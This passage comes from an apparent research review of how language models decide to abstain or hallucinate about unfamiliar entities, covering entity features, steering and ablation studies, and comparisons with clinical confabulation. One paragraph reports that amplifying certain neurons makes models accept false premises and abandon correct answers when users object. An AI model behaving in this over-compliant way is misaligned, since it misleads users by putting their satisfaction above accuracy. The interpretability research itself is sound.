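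The push was large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. They give the model's replies about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, at increasing steering strengths. Without steering, the model gave Berlin as his birthplace. At a strength of 200, it abstained, citing a lack of access to real-time information. At 500, within the range they used for the main test, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player. At 1,200, the reply began with a meaningless word fragment. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong steering effect but found that values within the feature's natural range barely changed abstention.

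Ferrando and colleagues also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model then abstained much less. This is closer to a lesion than steering by adding the direction is, because it removes something from the model without adding an artificial signal. The result suggests that much of the chat model's ordinary abstention depends on this direction.

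The other models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B (an open model from Meta), showed similar but smaller effects. But in Llama, adding the known-entity direction did not reduce abstention.

### Recognition and the retrieval of facts

An attention layer has several heads, each of which copies certain information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence about a player, early heads gather the parts of the name onto its last token. Later heads copy the player's attributes from that token to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. For the name Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads raised the scores of words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

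The heads that extract attributes attended more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues changed this by steering. The unknown-entity direction reduced attention to a name even when the model had facts about it, and the known-entity direction increased attention to names it had no facts about. They compared both effects with those of ten random features, using a lower strength than in the abstention test. The known-entity feature raised average attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, its effect was larger than that of only one random feature, although the second-ranked unknown-entity feature had a larger effect than nine.

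The unknown-entity feature makes an apology more likely, and it also seems to suppress the retrieval of facts. When steering makes the model abstain about a famous player, part of the reason may be that the player's attributes no longer reach the point where the model needs them. Abstaining would then be a sensible response to missing information, even though the steering made that information unavailable.

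The entity features also act earlier than the checks that neuropsychologists propose. Schnider's filter and Moscovitch's strategic retrieval both operate on a memory that has already been activated. The entity features respond to the name itself, before later attention heads have moved any attribute to the end of the sentence, so they are closer to an estimate of whether a search will find anything than to a check on what it found.

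The same features had only a modest effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it knew an entity, as in "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. The unknown-entity direction reduced this lean for known names, and the known-entity direction slightly increased it for unknown ones. Evidently a model can abstain on questions about an entity and still tend to answer "Yes" when asked whether it knows that entity.

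Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict mistakes when a chat model does answer. In Gemma 2B, a model from the previous generation, they found one that was active just before the reply. On ordinary text, this feature fires on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is modest, but it relates to the answer to a particular question, not only to whether the model recognises a name.

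### The default circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Four months later, Lindsey and colleagues published an account of how such features connect. They formed hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, diagrams that estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They then tested these hypotheses by changing features in the model itself.

One graph shows the point at which the model begins its apology in response to the prompt "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." Features related to sports promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The researchers based that label on the texts that activate these features, in which the assistant questions a user's premise or says it has too little information.

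The "can't answer" features receive direct input from features that fire on almost any text in dialogue format, so abstention is the default whatever the question is about. Unfamiliar-name features also promote abstention, and they too appear to be on by default. The individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate them. On this account, a lack of evidence that the name is known is enough for the circuit to promote abstention, without positive evidence that Batkin is unknown.

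The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to Jordan, which activate known-entity and known-answer features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive, and the model answers "Basketball". The features specific to Jordan support this answer, as does a general pathway that favours naming a sport whenever the word "sport" appears.

If this is right, switching on the known-answer features should make the model answer the question about Batkin. When the researchers did this, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. The edit stopped the model from abstaining but supplied no facts about Batkin. When the researchers inhibited the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

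Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model abstain. The known-answer features may have kept inhibiting the "can't answer" features, so that the extra input from the name made too little difference. This explanation is consistent with the proposed circuit, but it would mean that the unfamiliar-name features play a smaller part than the diagram suggests. In Gemma 2 2B, however, steering with the unknown-entity feature did make the model abstain on a question about a famous player. The features in the two models may not be equivalent, or the steering in Gemma may have been strong enough to act by other routes.

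Most of the interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they identified are only part of the mechanism. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they could not have shown whether an unfamiliar name also reduces attention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it does in Gemma 2.

### What fine-tuning adds

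Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed pickleball when it was given an unfamiliar person's name and had to complete a sentence about their sport, as a base model would. It apologised instead of guessing only when the question was in dialogue format. Fine-tuning accounts for the difference, because the pathway that makes the model decline by default starts with features that respond to dialogue format.

Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning does not have to build the whole abstention mechanism from scratch. They found their features with SAEs trained on the base model, yet the features affected abstention in the chat model. The base model already distinguished known names from unknown ones, probably because this helps it predict text. Later attention heads can use the distinction to find where there are attributes to extract. Fine-tuning seems to have connected this existing distinction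 to a new behaviour, abstaining.

A small replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, also supports this. It used the base version of Gemma 2 2B and found no default abstention. After "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the most likely next word was "golf", at 12.1%. After the same words about Michael Jordan, it was "basketball", at 72.8%. The author then switched on the 4,697 features that were active only for Jordan in the Batkin prompt. Setting them to twice their usual strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top prediction. At five times, the probability fell to 1.6%.

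This edit differs from switching on the known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the Jordan features encode facts about Jordan as well as familiarity. That is presumably why the model described Batkin as a basketball player and not a chess player. The replication's ablation result is also hard to interpret, because removing all 4,697 features lowered the probability of "basketball" for Jordan by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about as much.

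### A familiar name without the fact

The circuit can also fail without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. A model that is going to answer will tend to give a plausible answer, which explains the choice of title but not why the model failed to abstain.

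For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about one of their co-authors, Josh Batson, who is less famous. The model replied that it could not confidently name a paper. Its "can't answer" features were active, with input from the dialogue format and from two features for unknown names, and none of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active. When the researchers switched on those known-answer features, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model made up an answer. Stronger edits had a larger effect.

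In the Karpathy case, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active without any edit, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model eventually abstained. The name was familiar enough to override the model's default of abstaining, although the model did not reliably produce the fact the question asked for.

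The Karpathy question is the best evidence about what the circuit measures, because the model is familiar with Karpathy but does not have the answer, and the circuit follows familiarity. A question about Jordan's sport cannot distinguish the two, because the model is familiar with Jordan and also has the answer. The Karpathy question is a single case, so it cannot show how often errors like this come from misplaced familiarity. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge, or only a plausible guess about what it is likely to know given the entities in the question. They expected that more advanced models might have more sophisticated circuits for this.

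*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found a similar separation in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Two simple statistics that measure how spread out a model's activations are distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 in models of every size. The number of familiar athletes about whom a model had reliable knowledge rose with model size, from 0 of 42 to 19 of 42, but no statistic of this kind tracked the increase. A small model can therefore register a name as familiar while having almost no reliable knowledge about the person.

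Other signals at a name may be more informative. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) cites Gottesman and Geva (2024), who trained probes (simple classifiers) on a model's activations at a name, before the model had generated anything. The probes predicted how accurately the model would answer questions about that entity, so the activations seem to contain a graded estimate of how much the model knows about it. Even a good estimate of this kind would not show that a particular fact was missing, because it is an average over questions.

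In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of made-up names. This would be expected if some invented names resemble real ones closely enough to activate known-entity features. However, the result is based only on the models' replies, and a model could also claim recognition because the question prompts it to.

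Checking the proposed answer rather than the name might have caught the Karpathy error. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found something like this check in the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to a version with "red". One set of attention heads responded when the object and colour matched, and another when they clashed. Changing the input to these heads from yellow to red turned the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers found no clear sign of the method they had expected, in which the model would work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question.

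This is closer to monitoring in the neuropsychological sense, because it concerns whether a particular statement is correct. But the statement was in the prompt, and the model was asked to judge it. Kamath and colleagues did not show that these heads check the model's own answers before it gives them. If they do, they did not stop the model from giving the paper about ImageNet as an answer.

### Answering first and correcting late

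Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both date from 2024. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a common mechanism in ten open models from five families, including newer ones such as Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. They studied the model's state just before the first token of its reply. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and they defined a margin:

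Δ = highest logit of any other token − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and a negative margin means it is about to abstain. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Because layers add their results to the residual stream, the margin is approximately the sum of contributions from individual attention heads and MLP layers, apart from a small fixed term. Positive contributions push the model towards answering, and negative ones push it towards abstaining.

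To find the components that promote answering or abstaining, the researchers gave each component an adjustable gate that could let its output through fully, partly or not at all. They trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one version, the training also favoured closing gates, and components whose gates stayed open counted as answer-promoting. In the other, it favoured opening gates, and components whose gates stayed closed counted as abstention-promoting. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

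The answer-promoting components tended to come earlier than the abstention-promoting ones. At 60–70% of the way through the layers, more than twice as many of them had appeared, and the numbers were nearly even only towards the end. Even when a model went on to abstain correctly, the running total of contributions kept moving towards answering until about 80% of the way through, then fell sharply. On average, the margin still favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions, so the late correction was either too weak or absent.

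Moderately strengthening the components had the expected effects. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, while the share of answerable questions on which they wrongly abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answer-promoting components had the opposite effects. Multiplying their output by ten or more almost eliminated wrongful abstention, but even multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by a thousand left many wrongful answers.

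Ablating the abstention-promoting components mostly turned abstentions into answers, as expected. Ablating the answer-promoting components should have done the opposite, but it also mostly turned abstentions into answers, and more often than the first ablation did. It changed 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and 3.4% from answering to abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Without them, the margin distinguished the two kinds far less well. This explanation is plausible, but it makes "answer-promoting" a poor description of the components. The gates had sorted them by how their contributions differ between the two kinds of question, not by whether they favor answering or abstaining on any one question.

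In these models, support for answering seems to build up first and support for abstaining appears late, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku abstention is the default and familiarity removes it. The two accounts may be compatible, because a default can be present in every dialogue and still take effect late. Lindsey and colleagues traced what activates the "can't answer" features, not the order in which support for answering and abstaining builds up across the layers. Their Batkin graph also contains a push towards naming a sport, which the abstention pathway has to outweigh.

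Nguyen and colleagues also used different questions. Some had no definite answer, some came with reading passages that lacked the necessary information, and some were problems with a supporting document removed. None of these sets specifically tests unfamiliar names, so a model could handle them without the entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the Karpathy error. Karpathy has written papers, so the model could have named one.

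## Models that register an unknown entity and answer anyway

If a simple classifier can tell from a model's activations that a name is unfamiliar, the information is present in the model, but later parts of the model may not use it. Ferrando's and Lindsey's groups found that editing certain features affected whether models declined to answer, at least when the edits were strong. Other researchers have since studied models that answer questions they should decline, even though their activations clearly distinguish those questions from others.

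### Perfect detection in Gemma 2 2B

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, in which Ferrando's group had obtained its strongest steering effects. They wrote 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matching questions about real things. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of question. From layer 5 of 26 onwards, the probe separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet when given a larger set of 100 questions about nonexistent things, the model made up answers to about 70% of them.

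One attention head in layer 9 also separated the two groups perfectly. The length of the name's input vector alone, before any layer had processed it, classified 83% of cases correctly, which suggests part of the signal reflects how unusual an invented name looks. Galeone and colleagues reply that the same attention head separated obscure real entities from famous ones almost perfectly, which is better evidence that it tracks familiarity.

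If the model used this information to decide whether to abstain, changing the information should change the decision. Galeone and colleagues computed a detecting direction from the difference between the average activations for fake and real entities. Adding this direction made the model abstain less often, the opposite of what they wanted. They also multiplied the activation of an SAE feature that fired on 88% of fake entities and no real ones by up to 50, and abstention did not increase. Ablating the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished fake from real entities changed nothing. Removing the detecting component from the residual stream left the model's next-token prediction for Norlandia essentially the same.

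The neuron ablation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it probably left most of the signal in place. All 500 neurons were in one layer, but the probe could already detect the distinction ten layers earlier, and each of the last eight layers added to it. Ferrando and colleagues had substantially reduced abstention in the same model by preventing every layer from writing along their unknown-entity direction. Their features were in the middle layers, while the SAE feature that Galeone and colleagues amplified was in layer 22, by which point the reply may have been largely determined. Gemma 2 2B seems to carry several signals of unfamiliarity, only some of which affect whether it abstains.

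### The angle between detecting and abstaining

Galeone and colleagues compared the direction that detects fakes with a direction that produces abstention. They measured the angle between them by its cosine:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular. This model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02 above or below 0.

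They built the abstaining direction from the model's output weights. These weights contain a vector for each token, and adding it to the residual stream raises that token's logit. They averaged the vectors for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", then subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built a second detecting direction the same way, subtracting the average for five confident openings, such as "Paris", from the average for five cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". This direction also separated fake entities from real ones almost perfectly. Its cosine with the abstaining direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The detecting direction built from activations had a cosine of −0.06 with the abstaining direction. The two detecting directions were also nearly perpendicular to each other, so no single direction can be called the model's detector.

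The cosine between the two word-based directions fell between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. Galeone and colleagues see this consistency as a sign of something that pretraining builds into language models. However, they used the same words in every model, and the lists overlap. "I" is on the cautious side of both directions and "The" is on the opposite side of both, while "It" counts as cautious in one and compliant in the other. Each shared word contributes 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20 to the dot product, with a minus sign for "It". If the vectors for different words were otherwise unrelated and equally long, the overlap alone would give

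cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

This is a rough estimate because word vectors are not unrelated, but it is close enough to 0.12 to cast doubt on the consistency. This doubt doesn't affect the broader finding that the detecting and abstaining directions are far from aligned, because the activation-based detector used no word list.

For comparison, Galeone and colleagues studied a choice of output format. When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped the result in markers that display text as code. A direction favouring an opening brace over those markers distinguished wrapped from clean output. Adding that direction removed the wrapping every time, whereas none of 100 random directions did. Galeone and colleagues describe the angle between the detecting and controlling directions as zero here, but only because the same vector serves as both.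 A separate format detector they built from activations was also nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction.

They therefore concluded that the cosine cannot predict whether a behaviour is easy to steer. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest cosine of the four models, at 0.20, which is still an angle of about 78 degrees, and it abstained on every fake. They call this contrast with Gemma a double dissociation. A more useful difference between format and abstention is that the direction controlling format was also a near-perfect detector, while the direction producing abstention separated fakes from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

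### A partial repair

Galeone and colleagues then tried to make the model abstain more by combining the two word-based directions:

*d*(θ) = *d*₁ cos θ + *d*₂ sin θ

Here *d*₁ is the detecting direction, and *d*₂ is the part of the abstaining direction that is perpendicular to it. At an angle θ of 15 degrees, the result is mostly *d*₁, with a weight of 0.97 on *d*₁ and 0.26 on *d*₂. They scaled it to about a fifth of the length of the residual stream vector before adding it.

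On 30 questions about invented names that sounded plausible, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", the model's abstention rate rose from 13% (4 questions) to 60% (18 questions). On 30 questions about names that sounded obviously invented, it rose from 40% to 73%. The model wrongly abstained on only one of 55 questions about real things.

This shows that the push helped, but not that the rotation did, because the 13% is the rate with no intervention and Galeone and colleagues do not report how the unrotated detecting direction performed on these questions. In an earlier trial on 20 easier questions about invented entities, the model abstained on 60% without intervention, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the 15-degree rotation. The last two figures differ by one question. Most of the improvement in that trial therefore came from the detecting direction itself, which is less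 surprising given that this direction favours words like "Unfortunately".

### Directions that detect and control

Many directions can separate known from unknown, so one chosen only for how well it separates them may have little influence on the reply. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) chose a direction by its influence on the reply. They gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions with passages that did not always contain the answer, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" if it was missing. They computed a candidate direction at each layer and at several token positions, and kept the one that most increased the probability of that reply.

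This direction also detected unanswerable questions nearly as well as a trained classifier. Adding it raised abstention to 96.8% on unanswerable questions and 95.2% on answerable ones, and subtracting it reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. Adding the direction therefore made the model more likely to abstain in general, but no better at distinguishing questions the passage answered from those it did not.

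Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, controlled abstention using questions closer to those about Norlandia. Their paired questions differed only in a name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the fictional *Starlight Reverie*. Like Galeone and colleagues, they averaged the activations for each kind of question and took the difference. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, adding this direction increased abstention and subtracting it reduced it, while random directions had no clear effect. The effect was smaller when they computed the direction from two separately collected sets of questions. A direction can evidently reflect differences in topic or wording that are unrelated to abstention, which may explain some of the failures to control abstention.

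Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that refusing harmful requests also seems to involve more than one direction, including a component it shares with knowledge abstention.

### Answerability in Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar gap on SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions that includes about 1,000 with no definite answer. A probe on layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones. A probe predicting whether the model would abstain correctly reached at most 74.1%. On average, the unanswerable questions the model answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those on which it abstained.

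These figures suggest that the model encodes answerability and its own abstention separately. But many of the unanswerable questions are subjective or hypothetical, and a model can discuss these sensibly without hallucinating. Answerable and unanswerable questions also use different vocabulary. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on the same question set, and also trained a classifier that saw only the words of each question. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 without using a language model, so differences in wording may explain much of a probe's near-perfect score.

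Wagner then used questions that people had posted on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The words alone scored 0.59, and probes on the models' activations scored 0.69 to 0.73. The models' confidence in their answers was close to useless, at 0.50 to 0.58. The activations therefore still carry a signal when the wording reveals less, though it is far from perfect, and the models were not using that information well. When Wagner told a model to check the premise of each question, it challenged 57% of the questions whose premises were sound. Giving that instruction only when the probe detected a problem tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

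None of this shows whether the signal can affect abstention in Llama. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* by extracting a direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question. Adding it made Llama 3.1 8B and two other models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions they had previously answered. In Llama, the added vector was about two-thirds as long as a typical residual stream vector. Adding the direction also produced false statements. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered model denied that there was any record of such a person, although the answer is Cleopatra. The direction can cause abstention when strengthened this much, but its ordinary values may have much less effect, as Che and Li found for the entity features in Gemma.

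### Neurons linked to hallucination

A warning signal might go unused because something else pushes the model harder towards answering. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity predicts false answers. They trained a classifier on trivia questions with a penalty that forced it to use few neurons. In six models, fewer than one in a thousand neurons predicted false answers to new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. The classifiers usually worked on questions about invented things too, but for Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on those questions fell to 43.1%, lower than with random neurons.

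Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero to three. Amplifying them generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and to give up a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers interpret this as over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of accuracy. If they are right, these neurons help push the model to comply, and a separate mechanism that monitors what the model knows would have to overcome that push.

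Later tests give more support to the claim that these neurons predict hallucination than to the claim that they control it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) again found neurons in Gemma 3 4B that predicted false answers well. Silencing them lowered accuracy on trivia by 2.4 percentage points, and the drop in a related medical model was 0.9 points. The scoring method counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of this small drop could come from more refusals, which the over-compliance account predicts. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found that the classifiers' average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a subject area to 0.563 in other areas. A single group of neurons is therefore unlikely to explain hallucination in general.

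### Missing signals and unused signals

A model can fail to abstain because it produces no internal signal that an entity is unknown, or because it produces the signal but the signal does not affect the reply. The false answers may look identical in both cases. Amplifying the signal cannot help in the first case, because the signal is absent.

Some hallucinations do appear to lack an internal warning, such as when a model builds a false answer from real knowledge about a familiar subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that such answers arise through much the same internal process as correct recall. Methods that detect hallucinations from internal states did poorly on these answers, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 in LLaMA. The false answer about Karpathy's paper fits this pattern.

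Models can also fail to use facts they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to choose between two candidates, and separate questions checked whether it knew the facts needed to rule one out and confirm the other. One Claude model answered both questions correctly for 60.66% of its wrong choices. This differs from failing to use a signal that an entity is unknown, but both failures show that a false answer is poor evidence of ignorance.

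A signal can also reach the output but be too weak to change the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small model judged whether conclusions followed logically and said "yes" every time. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was smaller for invalid conclusions but never fell below zero. The size of that preference separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured could behave similarly, with an unanswerable question moving the model towards abstention but not far enough. If so, shifting the threshold would fix the fault without changing the detector.

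Showing that a model doesn't use a signal is harder than showing that the signal is present. A probe may capture only part of the representation that governs a model's actions, so editing the probe's direction could have little effect even though the model uses the rest. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers this objection and replies that a model that leaves an accurate, easily readable estimate unused has still failed to turn information into action, whatever the reason. This is a fair description of the behaviour, but it doesn't tell a researcher which part of the model to repair.

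Attempts to correct such errors have had limited success even where detection appears excellent. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B would flag medical emergencies in 400 descriptions of patients. Probes separated emergencies from routine cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 65 of the 144 emergencies. The best intervention on this model corrected 19 of the 79 misses but caused it to miss 4 emergencies it had previously flagged. The probes' score probably overstates how well the model internally distinguished emergencies, since guessing from who wrote the text would classify 320 of the 400 cases correctly. Doctors had written 132 of the emergencies, while 188 of the 256 routine cases were real messages from patients.

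The main clinical accounts do not clearly separate a missing signal from an unused one. The reality filtering account attributes confabulation to a failure to mark memories as irrelevant to the present. Schnider allows that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex itself might abolish this signal, while damage to connected regions might leave it intact but stop it from reaching the areas that use it. Patients with either problem could say "yes" to too many pictures in his recognition task, which records only their answers. The strategic retrieval account has the same ambiguity. A patient who includes a wrong event when telling the story of Cinderella may not have detected the mistake, or may have detected it and failed to hold the answer back.

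Patients could feel certain even if their brains produced a warning signal and failed to use it, because Schnider's filter acts before a person is aware of what a memory contains. EEG recordings would therefore be better evidence than the patients' certainty of whether the signal is missing or unused. If a confabulating patient showed the normal frontal pattern in the second run of the recognition task and still said "yes" to the new pictures, the filter would be working and the fault would lie in how the brain used its signal. If the pattern had disappeared, the filter itself would more likely be at fault.

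## Whether disabling abstention in a model resembles confabulation

If researchers ablate whatever makes a chat model decline questions about unfamiliar names and it starts to invent answers, the result would look like confabulation. But the model might also give false answers instead of abstaining because the edit damaged its factual knowledge or made its replies worse in general. It would resemble a patient who can no longer check memories only if it stopped abstaining but kept its factual knowledge and still replied as well in general.

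### Conditions for a resemblance

For the ablation to resemble confabulation, the model must still be able to use the facts it has stored. While the ablation is in place, the model should still correctly answer questions about known entities that it answered correctly before. Researchers need to test this during the ablation because ablating activations doesn't change the weights, so the facts stored there always survive and become available again once researchers undo the ablation.

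To resemble confabulation, the edited model must abstain less often on unknown entities and instead give plausible answers made from real material. Schnider's patient combined real events from more than 25 years of his life into one episode. A model would do something comparable if it said that Batkin, a name it doesn't know, played a real sport, or if it credited an invented book to a real author. If it produced word fragments instead, the edit would have damaged more than its ability to abstain.

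Matched random ablations must not have the same effects. The random features should be matched for activity as well as number. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, and most SAE features are inactive on any given token, so a random sample of the whole SAE is too easy a comparison. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), an audit of SAE features in multiple-choice questions, used random features that were active in the same run. When features were steered at three increasing strengths, the effect grew at each step in 51.8% of 8,256 cases for one group of selected features, and in 46.6% of cases for the random active ones. Features that look relevant can therefore respond to steering much as random ones do.

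Suppose a model abstains on 80 of 100 questions about unknown entities and correctly answers 90 of 100 about known ones. After an ideal ablation, it might abstain on only 10 of the questions about unknown entities and still correctly answer about 90 of those about known ones. After random ablations of the same size, the numbers would stay near 80 and 90.

Amnesic patients would fail the condition about content for recent events, but these questions test general knowledge, which patients typically keep. A model that can no longer identify Michael Jordan has lost the kind of general knowledge that the psychiatrist still had.

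### Two hundred features in Qwen

Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, searched Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason before answering, for the entity features that Ferrando and colleagues had described. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. Two simple classifiers scored 0.859 and 0.887, but the differences were within statistical uncertainty. Steering with the feature had no detectable effect on how well the model's abstentions matched its knowledge.

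Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, about 0.3% of those in the SAE. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of 200. But the features may not offer a way to control abstention, because the ablation also made answers about known entities less accurate. Vicentino had Claude judge these answers, and the share that were wrong rose from 62% to 77%, while the share that were correct fell from 8% to 0%.

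The ablation therefore passed the test against random features but failed the one about content. Replies that were neither correct nor incorrect, which presumably included abstentions, fell from 30% to 23%. The net rise of 15 points in wrong answers equals the combined fall of 8 points in correct answers and 7 points in these other replies. Weaker abstention could account for the 7 points, but it can't explain the fall in correct answers.

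One possible explanation is that the ablation blocked access to the facts, since entity features in Gemma 2 and Llama also seem to affect retrieval. If some of the 200 features do the same in Qwen, removing them would leave the model able to retrieve little about a name it was given. This would resemble a retrieval problem more than a loss of monitoring.

This is also a poor test of whether content survives, because the model was right about known entities only 8% of the time before the ablation and so had few correct answers to lose. A better test would use questions the model nearly always gets right. Vicentino concludes that the features belong to a circuit that induces hallucination and are not useful for calibrating the model. Vicentino also concludes that outperforming random features is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a calibration mechanism.

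### Steering towards invention in Llama 3

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, came closer to leaving the model's knowledge intact, although they steered the model rather than ablating any of it. They wrote 1,510 prompts about real and invented things in eight categories, including proteins, celebrities, airports and legal questions. From the celebrity prompts, they computed a direction in the middle of Llama 3 8B that separated real names from invented ones, then added or subtracted it while the model answered the other prompts.

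One prompt asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist. Without steering, the model listed headaches, facial pain and weakness in the limbs. It replied that the disorder appeared to be fictional when steered away from invention, and described a gradual loss of movement, sensation and thought when steered towards it. Across the categories, stronger steering away from invention reduced made-up answers. With stronger steering towards invention, made-up answers increased up to a point and then declined, possibly because the edit added too much noise.

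Some of the answers Llama gave without any steering were built from real material. When asked about "Chlorokinase", an invented protein, the model described a photosynthetic reaction that a real enzyme, RuBisCO, carries out. When asked about *The Song of Seraphim* by the invented composer Ansel Roemer, its answer contradicted the questioner and attributed the piece to two real people, Charles Gounod for the music and Cardinal Newman for the words. These answers closely resemble the patients' recombined memories, but they came from an unedited model.

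At moderate steering strengths, the model kept giving information about real things, and only extreme steering made it say it did not know about them. Ardoin and colleagues infer that factual recall is more robust than invention. However, they used another language model as a judge and instructed it to check whether a reply contained information about the subject, not whether the information was correct. The results therefore show that the model kept answering, but not that its answers stayed accurate. For example, Llama's unsteered answer about Hangzhou airport would pass, although it put traffic at over 1.5 million passengers a day, or about 550 million a year, which is several times what any airport handles.

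Ardoin and colleagues compared their direction with directions computed in other ways, but not with random directions. They found similar effects in two Qwen models and in Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers, so the finding does not depend on one design. They warn that their single direction may combine several things, such as a signal that the topic is unknown and a tendency towards creative writing. If so, steering towards invention might make the model write fiction more readily without changing its monitoring.

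### The same edit in English and Arabic

The small replication on the base version of Gemma 2 2B made "basketball" the top prediction for Batkin by adding features from the Jordan prompt. It also tested this edit in Arabic. At their usual strength, the Jordan features raised the probability of the Arabic word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28.0%. At twice that strength, where the English edit worked best, the probability fell to 5.2% and the top prediction became the Arabic word for "against". At three times the usual strength, the top prediction was the German word for "against".

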